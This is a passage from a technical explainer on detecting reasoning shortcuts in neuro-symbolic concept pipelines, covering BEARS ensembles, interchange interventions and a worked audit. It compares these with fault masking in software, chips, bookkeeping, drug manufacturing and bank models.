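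As in training on both rules, four of the 27 relabellings survive. The new rule exposes any extractor that misses a pedestrian or reports one who isn't there, including the model that reports every hazard as a red light and the model that exchanges the two concepts. It hides three shortcuts, all of which get pedestrians right and go wrong about the red light when a pedestrian is present:

- reporting a red light whenever there is a pedestrian;
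- missing every red light that appears together with a pedestrian;
- doing both, so that the "red light" output is inverted in every scene with a pedestrian.

A third output function, such as a warning that sounds only when both hazards are present, would expose these three as well.

As with an audit sample, a high score on the new labels can hide failures on rare concepts. If pedestrians appear in 2% of scenes, a model that never detects one still scores 98% under the ambulance rule. Like training on a second task, the test saves effort mainly when the second label already exists, for example in a log of what ambulance drivers did.

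### Ensembles trained to disagree

If no second label exists, a developer can at least find out which concepts the labels leave open. Marconato, Bortolotti and colleagues (2024), in *BEARS Make Neuro-Symbolic Models Aware of their Reasoning Shortcuts*, train several extractors that all get the labels right but disagree about the concepts. They train the members one after another. Member t maximises

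log-likelihood of the labels + γ₁ · KL(p_t ‖ average of p₁ to p_t) + γ₂ · H(p_t).

Here p_t is the member's probability distribution over concepts. The KL term measures how far p_t is from the average distribution of the members so far. H is the entropy of p_t, and this term rewards the member for spreading its probability across concepts. The weights γ₁ and γ₂ set how much each term counts. The finished ensemble averages the members' concept probabilities.

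Suppose one member of an ensemble labels every hazard as a red light and another labels every hazard as a pedestrian. Both stop the car correctly, and so does their average, but the average gives each concept a probability of one half. If all the members recognise green lights, the averaged probability for that concept stays high. A user can see from these probabilities which concepts to distrust.

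To test this, Marconato and colleagues measured the *expected calibration error*. They grouped predictions by confidence, took the gap between average confidence and accuracy in each group, and averaged the gaps, weighted by group size. On MNIST-Half, a task with four sums of the digits 0 to 4, DeepProbLog's calibration error was 69% for concepts and 2% for labels. High confidence in the labels therefore did not indicate good concepts. BEARS reduced the concept error to 37%, while an ordinary ensemble reduced it only to 64%. On the driving images of BDD-OIA, BEARS reduced the error for all concepts jointly from 84% to 58%.

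These are large improvements, but a gap of 37 or 58 points between stated confidence and real accuracy is still wide. BEARS can also be uncertain about the wrong concept. The paper describes 0 as the only digit that MNIST-Half determines, and reports BEARS's uncertainty about all the others as a success. If the training data contain the usual sums 0 + 0 and 0 + 1, they also determine 1, so uncertainty about that digit is unwarranted.

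BEARS's uncertainty about concepts is useful for deciding what to label. In a task with coloured shapes, the experimenters started with ten labelled red squares, then requested labels for the objects whose concepts were most uncertain. Concept accuracy passed 90% after 50 requests with BEARS, but levelled off at around 75% when objects were chosen at random or by the uncertainty of a single DeepProbLog model. BEARS takes longer to train, because training time grows in proportion to the number of models in the ensemble, usually five to ten.

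### Why a single extractor may be unable to express doubt

Most neuro-symbolic pipelines predict each concept independently, given the image. In *Neurosymbolic Reasoning Shortcuts under the Independence Assumption*, van Krieken, Minervini and colleagues (2025) examined the limitations of this approach. They trained a shared extractor on pairs of images of 0 and 1, each pair labelled with the XOR of its digits. All 20 runs learned the labels, but 11 of them read every 0 as a 1 and every 1 as a 0.

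Given an image of a 0 and an image of a 1, an extractor that took account of this ambiguity would put probability ½ on (0, 1) and ½ on (1, 0). An independent extractor has only two numbers to set, the probabilities p₁ and p₂ that each image is a 1. The label 1 then has probability

p₁(1 − p₂) + (1 − p₁)p₂.

If the extractor is unsure of both digits, then p₁ = p₂ = ½, and the correct label gets a probability of only ½. That probability equals 1 only when the extractor is certain of one reading or certain of the opposite one, so a single extractor cannot be certain of the correct label while unsure of the digits. An ensemble can, because it averages over whole concept vectors. If one member outputs (0, 1) and the other (1, 0), the average puts probability ½ on each.

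Van Krieken and colleagues prove a general limit on when an independent extractor can spread its probability over all the concept vectors that the shortcuts leave possible. It can do so only if some concepts have the same value in all those vectors and the remaining concepts take every possible combination of values. The three "stop" vectors of the traffic rule fail this condition, so DeepProbLog can't be unsure about both hazards at once.

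*Autoregressive* extractors avoid the restriction by predicting the second concept in the light of the first. The experimenters compared them with independent ones, using two training losses. One was the usual label loss. The other rewards an equal spread over all concept vectors that fit the label. As a control they used a task without shortcuts, in which the label is 0 only if both digits are 1. All figures are percentages, and each cell gives label accuracy, concept accuracy and calibration error on the concepts:

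| Extractor and loss | XOR | Control task |
|---|---|---|
| Independent, label loss | 99.8 / 45.0 / 55.0 | 99.9 / 99.9 / 0.2 |
| Independent, equal spread | 51.5 / 46.3 / 28.7 | 70.6 / 46.3 / 30.2 |
| Autoregressive, label loss | 99.9 / 45.0 / 55.0 | 99.9 / 99.9 / 0.1 |
| Autoregressive, equal spread | 99.9 / 51.0 / 10.2 | 99.8 / 88.8 / 15.0 |

The 45% in the first row is an average over runs that got nearly every digit right or nearly every digit wrong. The third row shows that an extractor able to make uncertain predictions won't necessarily do so, because the label loss doesn't reward them. Adding the equal-spread loss makes its predictions uncertain on XOR, but also in the control task, where the labels determine every digit, and it loses 11 points of concept accuracy there.

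The theorem covers only pipelines designed to predict concepts independently. *Challenges, Opportunities, and Misconceptions in Neurosymbolic AI* (2026) points out that DeepProbLog's rules can express dependence between concepts, so the limit comes from particular models rather than the language. *Neurosymbolic Diffusion Models* (2025) describes a single network that can represent this dependence.

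Zhapa-Camacho and Hoehndorf (2026), in *A homotopy-type-theoretic generalization of neurosymbolic inference*, tested several of these methods on pairs of digit images, with the parity of each digit as the concepts and their XOR as the label. A single model learned the flipped convention in 11 of 20 runs. The calibration of ordinary ensembles depended on chance. Of two ten-member ensembles, one had a calibration error of 0.589, and the other had an error of 0.005 only because its members happened to split evenly between the two conventions.

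The paper's own method needs no ensemble. It takes the symmetries of the rule as given and averages the model's output over them. For XOR, it averages each prediction with its flipped version, which leaves the labels unchanged and lowers the calibration error to 0.013.

They also found that low calibration error can be misleading on its own. An independent extractor trained with the equal-spread loss gave every parity a probability of ½ and had a calibration error of 0.016, almost as low. But its label accuracy was 50%, because it had learned nothing. Uncertainty about the concepts is therefore informative only when the pipeline predicts the labels correctly.

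Uncertainty estimates reveal little about what the particular extractor under test has learned. Averaging its concept probabilities with their flipped versions gives 50% whether it learned the intended bits or the opposite ones. An ensemble shows what other extractors could have learned from the same labels. An auditor can use both methods to decide where to collect concept labels, but neither can replace those labels.

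### Interchange interventions

The tests so far examine only the extractor's outputs. An *interchange intervention* tests whether the later computation uses an intermediate value in the way the value's name suggests. The tester runs the network on two inputs, a *base* and a *source*, copies one intermediate value from the source run into the base run, and lets the base run continue. The intended rule determines what the label should now be.

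Suppose the base scene shows only a red light and the source scene only a pedestrian. The source has no red light, so copying its "red light" value into the base should remove the only hazard and give "go". The driving model that reports every hazard as a red light has the value 1 in both runs, so it still gives "stop" instead of "go", which exposes the shortcut.

For the traffic rule, this test is as strong as it could be, because only the identity passes out of 27 relabellings. The test copies the "red light" value between all pairs of scenes. When the source has no red light and the base has no pedestrian, the label should be "go", which forces the source's red-light output and the base's pedestrian output to be 0. When only one hazard is present, the label should be "stop", and since the other output is 0, the output for that hazard must be 1. For XOR, two of the 16 relabellings pass,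 the identity and the flip of both bits, because a flipped bit copied into a flipped pair still gives the right XOR.

With a shared extractor, the test adds nothing to an ordinary label check, because copying the reading of a digit from one pair into another has the same effect as putting that digit's image into the second pair and running the pipeline. The test also requires knowing the true concepts in both scenes, and if the pipeline has named outputs, comparing them directly with those concepts is simpler.

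Interchange interventions are therefore most useful for networks without named outputs, such as language models, where the tester must first find the concept. The usual method trains an *alignment map*, an invertible function that turns the network's internal state into new coordinates, one or more of which should hold the concept. The tester copies those coordinates from the source run into the base run, maps the result back and continues the run. Training adjusts the map so that the network's outputs match the intended algorithm's as often as possible. The score is the share of held-out base and source pairs for which they match.

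### Maps that make almost any network pass

A flexible enough map can succeed on a network that doesn't compute the concept at all. Sutter, Minder and colleagues (2025), in *The Non-Linear Representation Dilemma*, prove that a perfect map exists between any algorithm and any network under five assumptions:

- the possible inputs can be listed, as texts and digital images can;
- every layer keeps different inputs distinct;
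- every layer has some state that leads to each possible output;
- the network has enough neurons, in a suitable order, to match the steps of the algorithm;
- the network solves the task.

Experiments by Sutter and colleagues suggest that even the last assumption isn't always needed. They used sentences such as "Friends Juana and Kristi found a mango at the bar. Kristi gave it to", which should continue with "Juana". The proposed algorithm has one intermediate value, the order in which the names occur. With non-linear maps, they reached a score of 100% on untrained language models with random weights. A model with 410 million parameters began to solve the task only after about 3,000 training steps, but an eight-layer map scored nearly 100% at every stage of training. Linear maps came close to a perfect score only once the model was fully trained.

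The theorem shows that such a map exists, but it doesn't guarantee that training will find one that works on new inputs. The score was low when the test sentences contained names absent from the map's training data. A tester can therefore hold out names as well as sentences, and repeat the procedure on a network with random weights. If the random network also passes, the score is not evidence about the trained one.

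Allowing only linear maps is a further safeguard. *How Causal Abstraction Underpins Computational Explanation* (2025) notes that nobody had found a pretrained large language model that stores such a value non-linearly, although smaller networks do. But linear maps can mislead. In *Parasite Features*, Sutter, Yao and colleagues (2026) imagine a language model with an extra neuron that records whether the subject of a sentence is a man or a woman but connects to nothing later in the model. A separate direction in the internal state determines whether the model outputs "is" or "are".

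Suppose the neuron has the value −1 for a man and +1 for a woman, the number direction has the value −0.5 for a singular subject, and the model writes "are" when the number value is above 0. The state is then (−1, −0.5) for "the man" and (1, −0.5) for "the woman", and the model normally writes "is" after both. If the map treats the diagonal between the two directions as a single concept, copying that coordinate from "the woman" into "the man" adds 1 to both values and gives (0, 0.5), so the model writes "are". The test suggests that gender controls the verb, but the map created that connection by combining the two directions. Sutter and colleagues found such combinations in trained models, in tasks on grammatical agreement and two-digit addition. They conclude that a faithful concept must pass the interchange test, but that passing doesn't prove a concept faithful.

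This objection doesn't touch the driving example, where "red light" is a fixed output and nobody has to fit a map to find it.

### An audit on paper

In this example, a pipeline with a shared extractor and a fixed parity rule is trained on pairs of digit images that cover all 100 digit combinations. An auditor wants to know whether another project can reuse the extractor to read digits. The results below are invented, but each conclusion follows from the arithmetic.

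**Label score.** The pipeline labels 10,000 held-out pairs correctly, so its label error is below 0.03%. A parity label is wrong whenever the extractor gets the parity of exactly one digit in the pair wrong. The extractor must therefore separate even from odd digits almost perfectly, though it may swap the two groups. If it always reads a given digit the same way, 19,531,250 relabellings remain possible.

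**Outputs in use.** The auditor counts how often the extractor predicts each digit on the same images, which requires no new labels. All ten digits appear, each for about a tenth of the images. This rules out the mergers that trained networks often learn, but leaves the 28,800 one-to-one relabellings. If the extractor had used only two digits, the auditor could have rejected it at this step.

Old records contain the sums for 100 of the pairs, one for each ordered combination of digits. The auditor changes the output function from parity to addition and gets 50 correct sums. Every pair with one even and one odd digit is right, while pairs of even digits come out 2 too high and pairs of odd digits 2 too low. Two 4s give 10, so the extractor reads a 4 as a 5, and two 7s give 12, so it reads a 7 as a 6. Together, the pairs of equal digits show that it swaps 0 with 1, 2 with 3, 4 with 5, 6 with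 7, and 8 with 9. No other relabelling fits the sums, so the extractor gets every digit wrong.

**Renaming.** Because the relabelling is one-to-one, the auditor can undo it by exchanging the names of the outputs. After this change, all 100 sums are right. They don't test the repair, because the auditor used them to find it. The parity score doesn't test it either, because it was perfect before and after.

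**Concept labels.** A colleague labels 1,040 fresh images, 104 of each digit, and the renamed extractor classifies them all correctly. The auditor can be 95% confident that the error rate is below 5% for every digit. If the digits are equally common, the auditor can say with the same confidence that the overall error rate is below about 0.3%.

| Step | New labels | Result | Relabellings left |
|---|---|---|---|
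| Label score | none | 10,000 of 10,000 | 19,531,250 |
| Outputs in use | none | all ten | 28,800 |
| Sum instead of parity | 100 recorded sums | 50 of 100 | 1, with every digit wrong |
| Renaming and concept labels | 1,040 digits | 1,040 of 1,040 | 1, the intended one |

The auditor concludes that the original extractor is fit only for parity. The other project may use the renamed version on images from the same source, if it can accept an error rate of up to 5% on any one digit.

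## How other fields audit intermediate stages

Programmers, chip makers and accountants dealt with masked errors decades before concept extractors existed. Their methods only partly apply to learned pipelines, mostly because each field has a source of correct intermediate values that a pipeline usually lacks.

### Wrong values inside a program

A program can compute a wrong value halfway through and still return the right result. *An Empirical Study on Failed Error Propagation in Java Programs* (Jahangirova, Clark and colleagues, 2020) gives an example with one faulty line, which multiplies a whole number x by 3 instead of adding 2 to it. If the new value is positive, the next line replaces it with its remainder after division by 4.

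| Input | Correct value after the line | Faulty value | Correct output | Faulty output |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 3 | 3 | 3 | 3 |
| 4 | 6 | 12 | 2 | 0 |
| 5 | 7 | 15 | 3 | 3 |

The input 4 exposes the fault, but 5 doesn't because 15 and 7 leave the same remainder. No positive odd input exposes it, since the faulty and correct values differ by 3x − (x + 2) = 2(x − 1), which is a multiple of 4 whenever x is odd. A coarser output would hide the fault on more inputs. If the program reported only whether its result is at least 0, the input 4 would pass too.

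Software testers call a right output from a faulty line *coincidental correctness*. In 1992 Jeffrey Voas divided the route from a fault to a wrong output into three events. The program has to execute the faulty line, the line has to "infect" the program with a wrong value, and the wrong value has to propagate to the output:

P(wrong output) = P(execution) · P(infection, given execution) · P(propagation, given infection).

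The faulty line runs for every input from 1 to 100. It produces a wrong value for 99 of them, and 50 of those 99 lead to a wrong output. Multiplying these three rates gives 1 · 0.99 · 0.505 = 0.5, so a random test has an even chance of exposing the fault.

A concept extractor runs on every input, so its execution probability is 1. Infection corresponds to a concept error, and propagation to a concept error that changes the label. In the driving model that reports every hazard as a red light, infection occurs in two of the four kinds of scene and propagation in none.

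Software testing is only a partial comparison. Jahangirova and colleagues count something as a fault only if at least one input makes the output visibly wrong, so enough tests will eventually find every fault. A reasoning shortcut causes no visibly wrong output on any input in the data distribution's support, so by this definition it isn't a fault until someone changes the data or the rule.

### Squeeziness

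Masking requires a *collision*, in which two different internal states lead to the same output. In 2012 Clark and Hierons proposed an information measure, *squeeziness*, that correlates strongly with how likely collisions are. *Coincidental Correctness in the Defects4J Benchmark* (2018) gives the formula for a function with input I and output O:

squeeziness = H(I) − H(O).

H is the entropy in bits, so squeeziness is the amount of information that the function destroys. XOR with equally common inputs reduces two bits to one, so its squeeziness is one bit. The table gives the squeeziness of four output functions, again with all concept vectors equally common. Its last column gives the chance that the label stays right when a random wrong vector replaces the true one.

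| Output function | Bits in | Bits out | Squeeziness | Share lost | Random error masked |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| XOR of two bits | 2 | 1 | 1 | 50% | 33% |
| Red light or pedestrian | 2 | 0.81 | 1.19 | 59% | 50% |
| Sum of two digits | 6.64 | 4.03 | 2.61 | 39% | 6% |
| Parity of the digit sum | 6.64 | 1 | 5.64 | 85% | 49% |

By the raw figures, addition masks more than XOR, although it masks random errors far less often. Clark, Hierons and Patel address this weakness in *Normalised Squeeziness and Failed Error Propagation*. They show that squeeziness can't be used to compare programs with different input domains, and they propose a normalised version. Dividing the loss by the number of input bits, as in the fifth column, puts addition below XOR.

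Squeeziness also has a simple relation to the number of shortcuts. If N concept vectors are equally common and M(y) of them share the label y, the information lost is

(1/N) · Σ M(y) · log₂ M(y), summed over all labels y.

The sum without the factor 1/N is the base-2 logarithm of ∏ M(y)^M(y), the number of relabellings that keep every label right when the extractor sees the whole input. That number is therefore 2^(N × squeeziness). It is 2⁴ = 16 for XOR, 2^4.75 ≈ 27 for the traffic rule, and 2^261.3 ≈ 4.7 × 10⁷⁸ for addition, matching the direct counts.

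Patel, Hierons and Clark (2021) tested several information measures against the probability of masking, which they estimated using *mutants*, copies of a program into which a tool has inserted faults. Several measures ranked programs in nearly the same order as the masking probability, including normalised squeeziness, which is simpler to compute than most of the others.

An engineer could use squeeziness in the same way to predict how many scattered concept errors a label check will miss, but not to predict the effect of a shortcut. For example, addition masks only 6% of random wrong readings, yet it masks every error made by an extractor that swaps the two digits.

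### Real bugs and internal checks

Jahangirova and colleagues found that earlier studies reported rates of masking in software from 7.4% to 78%. The rates vary this much partly because the studies used different definitions and mostly artificial faults. Ibias, Hierons and Núñez cite an experiment by Masri and colleagues in which masking affected at least 60% of the tests in 13% of the programs.

In their own experiment, Jahangirova and colleagues took 386 real bugs, each paired with its corrected code, from six Java projects. They aimed to run every faulty passage 1,000 times with different inputs, and compared the variables in the faulty and corrected versions at matching points. When they tested single methods, they found practically no masking of real bugs and a masking rate of 3.7% for 1,125 mutants. They then tested one of the projects, a compiler, as a whole on 3,779 JavaScript files,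 and the masking rate for its 132 bugs was 11.4%.

They conclude that checking the result is enough for a single method, while tests of a whole system should also check intermediate steps. The evidence for whole systems comes from one program, because the other five projects are libraries that don't run on their own. The sample also leaves out bugs that never affected any output, because it contains only those that developers noticed and fixed.

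Programmers check intermediate values with *assertions*, statements that raise an alarm if a condition is false. In the example, an assertion directly after the faulty line could require the new x to equal the old x plus 2. It would catch the fault on the input 5, even though the final output is right. Voas and Miller proposed putting assertions where a wrong value is least likely to reach the output, as a compromise between having none and having one after every line.

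In a pipeline, the assertion belongs directly after the concept stage. A programmer can assert that a variable equals "old x plus 2" because the specification determines the value, but nobody can write a formula for "this image contains a pedestrian", so a full check needs human labels. Developers can still assert partial conditions without labels, such as that a traffic light is never red and green at once, but the faulty driving model satisfies that condition.

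### Access to the inside of a chip

A chip has far more internal connections than pins, and its logic gates mask defects. An AND gate with 20 inputs, for example, outputs 1 only if all of them are 1. If a defect holds one input permanently at 0, the output is wrong only when all 20 should be 1. Random test patterns produce that combination about once in a million tries.

Engineers describe the problem with two properties of an internal line. Its *controllability* is how easily a tester can set it to a chosen value, and its *observability* is how easily a change in its value reaches a point that the tester can read. The standard way to improve both is a *scan chain*. It uses the chip's flip-flops, the memory cells that hold its state between clock ticks. In test mode, extra wiring joins them into one long chain, and the tester proceeds as follows:

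1. Shift a chosen set of values into the flip-flops.
2. Let the chip run normally for one clock tick.
3. Shift the new values out and compare them with the values that a simulation of the defect-free design predicts.

A long computation thus becomes a series of one-tick tests, so later steps cannot mask an error before it is read. A pipeline with named concepts offers similar access, since developers can read the concepts and can also set them by hand, as in an intervention, to test the output function alone. However, developers cannot simulate the correct concept values the way chip testers can simulate every flip-flop from the chip's design, because no design determines which concepts a photograph contains.

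Reading out every value takes time, so many chips compress their test responses into a *signature* of k bits. A response of n bits can take 2ⁿ forms. If the compression spreads them evenly, each signature belongs to 2^(n−k) responses, one of which may be the correct one. The chance that a random wrong response has the correct signature is

(2^(n−k) − 1) / (2ⁿ − 1) ≈ 2^(−k).

With 16 bits, that is about one in 65,000.

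This estimate assumes that every wrong response is equally likely. Suppose a response has eight bits and a two-bit signature, made up of the parity of the four odd-numbered bits and the parity of the four even-numbered bits. Of the 255 wrong responses, 63 have the correct signature, or about a quarter, as the formula predicts. But whichever test patterns are used, a defect that inverts all eight bits always passes, because it inverts an even number of bits in each group, while a defect that inverts exactly one bit is always caught.

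The same mistake is easy to make with parity labels, because the masking rate for random errors doesn't apply to an extractor that flips both bits in every XOR pair.

A different signature can reveal errors that the old one masks. If the two parities covered three and five bits, inverting all eight bits would change both parities. Similarly, scoring the same extractor with a new output function can reveal extractor errors that the original function masks.

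### Ledgers that balance

In double-entry bookkeeping, a business records each transaction as a debit in one account and an equal credit in another. A *trial balance* lists the balances of all accounts and checks that total debits equal total credits. If they don't, the books contain an error. If they do, several kinds of error remain possible:

| Error | Example | Effect on the totals |
|---|---|---|
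| Wrong account | A £300 van repair recorded as part of the van's purchase price | None |
| Wrong amount on both sides | An invoice for £540 entered as £450 | Both £90 too low |
| Omission | A sale that nobody recorded | Both too low by the same amount |
| Reversal | Debit and credit exchanged | None |
| Compensating errors | One debit £100 too high, another £100 too low | None |

The wrong-account error moves an amount from one debit account to another, which doesn't change the total, just as swapping two digits that are being added doesn't change their sum. The error causes harm when someone uses the separate accounts. After the van error, the year's repair costs are £300 too low, and the reported profit is too high.

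Auditors respond by *vouching*, which means comparing selected entries with their invoices, receipts or contracts. Vouching the van entry would reveal a repair bill, but it wouldn't reveal the missing sale, because there is no entry to select. To find omissions, auditors trace a sample of documents into the books.

In a concept audit, checking the pedestrians that the extractor reports corresponds to vouching, and sampling by true class corresponds to tracing.

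Auditors also check a company's books against records that other people keep. If a clerk credits one customer's payment to another customer, the books still balance, but when the auditor writes to the first customer to confirm the debt, the customer's figure will differ from the one in the books. This confirmation can distinguish accounts that the trial balance adds together, much as a second output function can distinguish concept vectors that share a label.

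Vouching is the closest of these practices to a concept audit, since both compare sampled intermediate values with outside evidence. The evidence is better in accounting because someone usually wrote the invoice at the time of the transaction and for a purpose other than the audit, while an annotator has to reconstruct a scene from an image.

### Drug factories and the limits of product testing

Drug makers test finished products, but regulators don't accept those tests as proof that a factory works properly. The US Food and Drug Administration's *Guideline on General Principles of Process Validation* (1987), written for makers of drugs and medical devices, explains that some product tests are too insensitive, some would destroy the product, and some don't reveal every variation that affects safety.

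Sterility tests can miss rare contamination because they sample few vials. If one vial in 1,000 is contaminated, a random sample of 20 will contain no contaminated vials about 98% of the time (0.999²⁰). This is much less of a problem for label checks, because a held-out set can contain thousands of examples and testing doesn't use them up.

Other cases in the 1987 guideline are closer to a reasoning shortcut. In one, a manufacturer's heart valves met every specification for material and dimensions, but their supports broke in use. Machining had left microscopic scratches on the wire frame, which led to metal fatigue. Measuring more valves wouldn't have helped, because the scratches didn't change the dimensions. The FDA notes that fatigue tests under simulated use could have detected the problem. These are still tests of the finished product, more like testing a pipeline under a new rule than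 inspecting its concepts.

In another case, a firm made a skin medicine with purified water and relied on an indicator on the purifier to decide when to clean it. The indicator measured electrical conductivity, so it didn't detect the bacteria that grew in the equipment and contaminated the medicine. As with the "red light" output, users trusted a signal for something it didn't measure.

The current version, the FDA's *Process Validation* (2011), states that even inspection between the steps can't adequately assure quality by itself. Manufacturers have to understand what makes their product vary and control each step accordingly. The FDA divides the work into three stages:

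- *process design*, in which the manufacturer defines the process from what it learned in development;
- *process qualification*, which tests whether the process can reliably produce at commercial scale;
- *continued verification*, which monitors the process during routine production.

The FDA lists the 2011 document as final guidance. Its recommendations aren't binding, but US law requires manufacturers to validate their processes. *End Product Testing versus Process Validation*, an article on a trade website, describes a company that received an FDA warning letter for selling a product without validation. The company offered to summarise its release tests, including the drug content and microbial counts of past batches. The FDA rejected this because the company couldn't show with enough certainty that its batches had the required strength, quality and purity.

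Process control transfers poorly to neural networks. A validated process should give the same product each time, but repeated training runs on XOR produced opposite concepts. Each trained extractor therefore needs its own concept check.

The FDA's advice on process changes applies better to learned pipelines. The 1987 guideline describes a tablet maker that replaces its blender but keeps the old mixing times. The new blender may mix less evenly and produce tablets of different strengths, so the manufacturer should validate the process again. The retinal pipeline made errors on another make of scanner, so a new camera calls for the same caution.

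The FDA also warned in 1987 that pass-or-fail results may be too coarse to assess a process, because measured values can show a drift before any unit fails. Label accuracy is also pass-or-fail, since each prediction is either right or wrong. Label loss is a finer measurement, but a shortcut that confidently predicts the correct labels keeps it at zero too.

### Bank models that predict the right total

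Errors inside a bank's model of loan losses can cancel. A simple credit model multiplies the probability that a borrower defaults by the share of the loan that the bank then loses. If the true values are 2% and 50%, the expected loss is 1% of the loan. A model that estimates 4% and 25% gives the same 1%, so comparing predicted with actual losses would not reveal either error. The error in the default probability matters once the bank uses that probability separately, for example to refuse anyone above 3%.

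On 17 April 2026 three US supervisors replaced the guidance on such models in force since 2011. The Federal Reserve's *Revised Guidance on Model Risk Management* (2026) names two components of validation, alongside continued monitoring. *Outcomes analysis* compares a model's outputs with actual outcomes, and a held-out label score is one such test. A review of *conceptual soundness* examines the model's design, assumptions and data. In the credit example, a reviewer could find that the estimated default rate is twice the rate in the bank's records.

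The supervisors also warn that an accurate, sound model can carry high risk if a bank misuses it, and they advise further analysis before extending a model to a new use. The same advice would apply to reusing an extractor with a different output function. For models whose theory is hard to evaluate, they suggest interpretability measures or comparison with other models. Neither is a safe substitute for concept labels, since two extractors can share a shortcut.

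The guidance is a weak standard for auditing intermediate values because it prescribes no test and no error limit, and supervisors won't criticise a bank merely for not following it. It is meant mainly for banks with more than $30 billion in assets. It excludes generative and agentic AI as too new, but its principles apply to other AI models, which would include a concept pipeline that scores loan applications. *Model Risk Management* (2026), from the Office of the Comptroller of the Currency (OCC), announces the same guidance to the national banks that the OCC supervises.

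### How far apart inspections can be

Checking every stage of a many-stage process may require too many resources. In *The Critical Horizon*, Emadi (2026) asks where to put a limited number of inspections. The applications include semiconductor production and the written reasoning of language models.

In the model, an item passes through H stages, and a final test passes or fails it. After each stage the item is in some state, such as "within specification", "marginal" or "defective". An engineer wants to know from the final results whether stage t works properly. A fault there changes how often each state occurs, and Δ² measures the size of that change. Every later stage blurs the difference, because good and bad items can end up in the same state. At most a fraction η of Δ² survives each stage, so at most

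η^(H−t) · Δ²

is left at the final test. If a stage has two possible states and swaps them with probability p, then η = (1 − 2p)², the square of the factor in the parity formula. A 5% chance of a swap gives η = 0.81.

To tell a working stage from a faulty one, with the two error probabilities adding up to at most ε, the engineer needs at least

n ≥ (1 − ε)² / (η^(H−t) · Δ²)

final results. Turning this around gives the *critical horizon*, the greatest distance from a stage to the next inspection at which n results could be enough:

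distance ≤ ln(n · Δ² / (1 − ε)²) / ln(1/η).

Emadi's example is a chip factory with 50 stages, η = 0.85, Δ² = 0.2 and ε = 0.1. With 10,000 wafers, the horizon is about 48 stages, so the final test can't cover the start of the line. Adding an inspection after stage 25 leaves at most 25 stages between checks, which lowers the formula's minimum number of wafers from about 13,700 to 236. Emadi assumes that each wafer costs $10 to test at the end and $50 to inspect, so the minimum cost falls from about $137,000 to $14,000.

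If all stages blur equally, m inspections should be evenly spaced, which keeps the longest gap at H/(m + 1), rounded up. In a simulation with 20 stages and three inspections, even spacing gave a worst-case error of 0.41, compared with 0.77 when the inspections all came early or all came late. Emadi built the simulated process to fit the model, so the result confirms the calculation but doesn't show that real factories behave this way.

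When stages blur unequally, each contributes ln(1/η) for its own η, and the total between two inspections must not exceed ln(n · Δ²) − 2 · ln(1 − ε). The rule places each inspection as late as this limit allows. Emadi applies it to a customer's 50 contacts with a company, of which the first 11 have η = 0.6 and the rest 0.95. With 1,000 customers and Δ² = 0.3, the limit is 5.91. The first 11 contacts contribute 5.62 and the next five bring the total to 5.88, so the inspection goes at contact 16. The remaining 34 contacts contribute only 1.74 and need no further inspection.

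The model assumes that the next state depends only on the current one, that later stages treat items the same way whether or not stage t is faulty, and that every stage in the evenly spaced case blurs the signal at least a little. The engineer also has to estimate η and Δ² from pilot data.

A more serious limitation is that the spacing formulas can show where inspections are too sparse, but don't guarantee that the permitted ones are good enough. Emadi proves that an inspection beyond the horizon can't work with n results, but also claims that one within the budget will work, which doesn't follow from the proof. Suppose a faulty stage flips both bits of a pair half the time, and the inspection directly after it records only their XOR. Flipping both bits leaves the XOR unchanged, so the inspection can't detect the fault however many items it covers.

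In a two-stage pipeline, a reasoning shortcut can't be detected from the label, even though the label comes directly after the concepts. Detecting one requires inspecting the concepts themselves.
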